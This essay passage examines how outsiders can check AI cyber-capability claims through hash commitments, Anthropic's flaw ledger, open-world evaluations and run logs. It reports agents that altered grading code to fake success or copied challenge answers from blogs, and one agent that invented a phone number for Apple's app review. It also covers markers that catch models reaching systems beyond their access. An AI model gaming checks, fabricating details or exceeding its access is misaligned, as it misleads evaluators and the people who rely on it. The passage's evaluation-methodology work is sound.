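One of these anecdotes shows how easily a result can be repeated without its conditions. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. Schneier on Security described these as 181 usable attacks. But according to a footnote in the original post, the model attacked a stand-in for part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox or other extra defences. The result therefore doesn't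 show that any of the 181 would work against an ordinary copy of the browser. Anyone could check this because Carlini and colleagues stated the condition, but if a company left out such a condition for a private target, outsiders might never notice.

### Five ways to allow some checking

Testers have found several ways to let outsiders check part of a result without seeing the whole target.

| Method | Example | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must trust |
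|---|---|---|---|
| Testing service for withheld programs | SRE-Bench | How a chosen model scores, and whether the score repeats | That the tasks are sound, secret and correctly graded |
| Scores without tasks | SWE-bench Pro's startup code | Whether the scores fit together and fit the public results | The tasks, the grading and the test runs |
| Replay of each finding | DeepBinary | That a flaw is real, given the crash program and the same version of Windows | The number of failed attempts, and any finding too dangerous to release |
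| Dated snapshot | FrontierCyber | Which version of the test each model faced, and when | The contents of any challenge that the tester hasn't published |
| Hash commitment | Anthropic's ledger of flaws | Once opened, that a document existed when its hash appeared | Until then, everything about the document's contents |

An outsider can check a testing service, for example by submitting the same model twice under different names. Matching scores would suggest that the service is consistent, but not that its tasks measure the right skill. Spence and colleagues had to find the text-search shortcut in SRE-Bench's early version themselves, because nobody else could inspect it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since an agent that runs on a commercial model sends parts of each program to the model developer's servers.

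Scores are harder to check when the tasks are private. OpenAI's engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because they could read the tasks, but outsiders can't read the 276 startup tasks. It would help a lot if an independent auditor confidentially inspected a random sample. If the auditor checked 50 of the 276 and found none broken, outsiders could be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 5% of the whole set were broken.

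Replay gives strong evidence that a particular flaw exists, but it covers only the successes. A company could demonstrate ten real flaws without revealing whether the model needed ten attempts or ten thousand. Publishing a finding lets outsiders check one model's result, but it also makes the target less useful for testing the next model. Irregular points out that once a flaw is public, the same discovery can't serve as an uncontaminated test again.

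Snapshots only partly solve this problem, because they keep the software unchanged but can't stop information about it from spreading. Each FrontierCyber snapshot fixes the challenges, software versions, settings, scoring rules and date. The software may be the latest version or an older one with a known flaw. Irregular labels the two differently because the older one doesn't test discovery.

Irregular also places markers in its systems, such as an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably reached something it shouldn't have. This is evidence of partial success that doesn't depend on the model's own account. But outsiders can check it only if they can see the record of the run.

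### Anthropic's hash commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a document. Even a small change to the document gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret report now and the report later, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed.

The April post by Carlini and colleagues contained 15 hashes, including the two for closed-source products. They admitted that a hash does not show what is in a document, which could be empty. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws they had reported by the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August.

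It is uncertain whether Anthropic has kept this promise. A 17 July copy of the post still showed all 15 hashes, but that was before the August deadline, and stored copies don't always preserve links. Anthropic's later ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November, doesn't settle the question because it leaves out closed-source findings. It also uses a longer type of hash, so nobody can match its entries to the April ones by comparing the strings.

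Anthropic has opened other commitments in the ledger. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026) gives a commitment date of 9 April and a publication date of 17 August, about two weeks after the patch. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the finding and confirmed that it was a real flaw of medium severity.

A second opened entry shows that a commitment date can be earlier than its hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) concerns Botan, an open-source cryptography library, and is probably about a flaw that the April post mentioned without naming the project. The entry gives 28 March as the commitment date, but the document behind the hash has a creation date of 14 May, so nobody could have calculated the hash in March. Anthropic does warn that this can happen, and says that commitment dates come from its own records.

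To check when a hash appeared, a sceptic therefore needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time. The date of the Botan report is easier to check. According to the entry, the project's maintainers acknowledged the report on 27 March, so they could confirm the date.

A company could also publish hashes of thousands of doubtful findings and reveal only the good ones. The rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) limit this by keeping hashes in the ledger even after Anthropic withdraws a finding. Outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they can't see what was in a finding if Anthropic withdrew it before publishing the details.

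The ledger has already allowed some outside scrutiny. About three weeks after its launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline but still unpublished. In several other cases, the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so someone else may have found the flaw first. These checks were not possible with the April hashes, which came without reporting dates.

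### Open-world evaluations

Another response is to give up some repeatability and study a few realistic tasks closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for tests in which an agent works on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and people examine in detail what it did. A person may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a check that the user is human.

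They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what an AI can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, because benchmarks tend to have small budgets and a rate limit or an awkward button may make an agent fail.

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which required signing the app, writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, although a person had to help once when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review process. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest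 went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Apple's review process is private, but outsiders can check part of the result because the app is in the store. They depend on the researchers' account for how much help the agent had.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Five successes in five attempts would be about that unlikely at a 55% success rate, so they would make lower rates implausible. At the same price per attempt, they would cost $5,000. Larger projects cost far more. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents built a compiler for about $20,000.

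Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models cleanly, because results may vary more between runs than between models. The internet also changes, so a later model may find help online that an earlier one couldn't. They present these evaluations as an early warning of what AI can do, to be used alongside benchmarks.

This is a sensible role for realistic tests, but they can still have selection bias, because researchers choose the task and may be more likely to write up a striking success than a dull failure. An agent that can publish an iPhone app may not be able to change a bank's payment system, so several such tasks, chosen by a rule announced in advance, would be more informative than one.

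### What run logs add

A run log records what an agent received, each step it took and how its answer was graded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs changed how a score should be interpreted. Some agents had found the answers to security challenges on blogs, and others had altered the grading code to report success. Other scores were too low. A scoring fault understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%, and in some tests, faulty tool use accounted for at least half of the failures.

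Kirgis and colleagues also examined a test in which agents serve airline customers. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had made the test understate by nearly 50% how reliably the leading agents could solve the same task five times in a row. But the logs also showed agents making mistakes that didn't show up in the scores and could be disastrous with real customers.

Logs are particularly useful for comparing public and private targets. If a model does worse on a private program, the log may show whether it misunderstood the code, refused to continue or lacked a tool. In the test on Windows services, for example, the standard agents scored zero because they lacked the necessary tools.

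However, the log of a run on a private program may contain much of that program, so the tester can't publish it. The tester could publish the logs for public targets and let an independent auditor read the private ones in confidence. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and reviewers may miss important events. The two papers share several authors, so they don't support the method independently of each other, but many of the cases come from other organisations.

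### What a report should state

Readers can judge selection bias much better if a report on a capability test states:

- which population the result is meant to describe;
- how the testers chose the targets;
- the results for each type of target;
- which targets, runs or findings they left out, and why;
- how low or high the overall result could be, given the types they didn't test.

Anthropic's dashboard, for example, shows that Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. A reader might conclude that about 94% of the flaws Claude reports in any software are real.

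The dashboard covers open-source software. Anthropic says it gives priority to serious flaws, but it doesn't say how it picks projects or how many it searched without finding anything. In April, Carlini and colleagues gave this kind of information for one internal test. They ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It caused a little over 600 crashes, so about nine runs in ten caused none.

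The dashboard doesn't divide the results by type of program, but its division by severity shows why a breakdown matters. The outside firms gave the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of the findings they compared. But they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, and rated most of the others one level lower. The 88% figure comes mainly from the 1,128 findings that Claude rated high, where the firms agreed 96% of the time.

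The dashboard also explains fairly fully what the 94.2% includes and leaves out. The firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' check. Anthropic also explained that three of its totals fell between October and November because it had stopped counting many duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

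The dashboard gives no limits for the unreviewed candidates, but readers can calculate them. The share of real flaws among all 37,966 candidates would be 15.8% if none of the unreviewed ones were real and 99.0% if all of them were. If the unreviewed candidates are at least half as likely to be real as the reviewed ones, but no more likely than them, the range narrows to between 55% and 94%.

None of these figures applies to closed-source software. Based on the dashboard, the share of reported flaws that are real could be anywhere from 0% to 100% there. If the bank ran the model on its own payment software, it could have experts check 100 randomly chosen flaws from the model's reports. That would estimate the share of real flaws to within about 10 percentage points.
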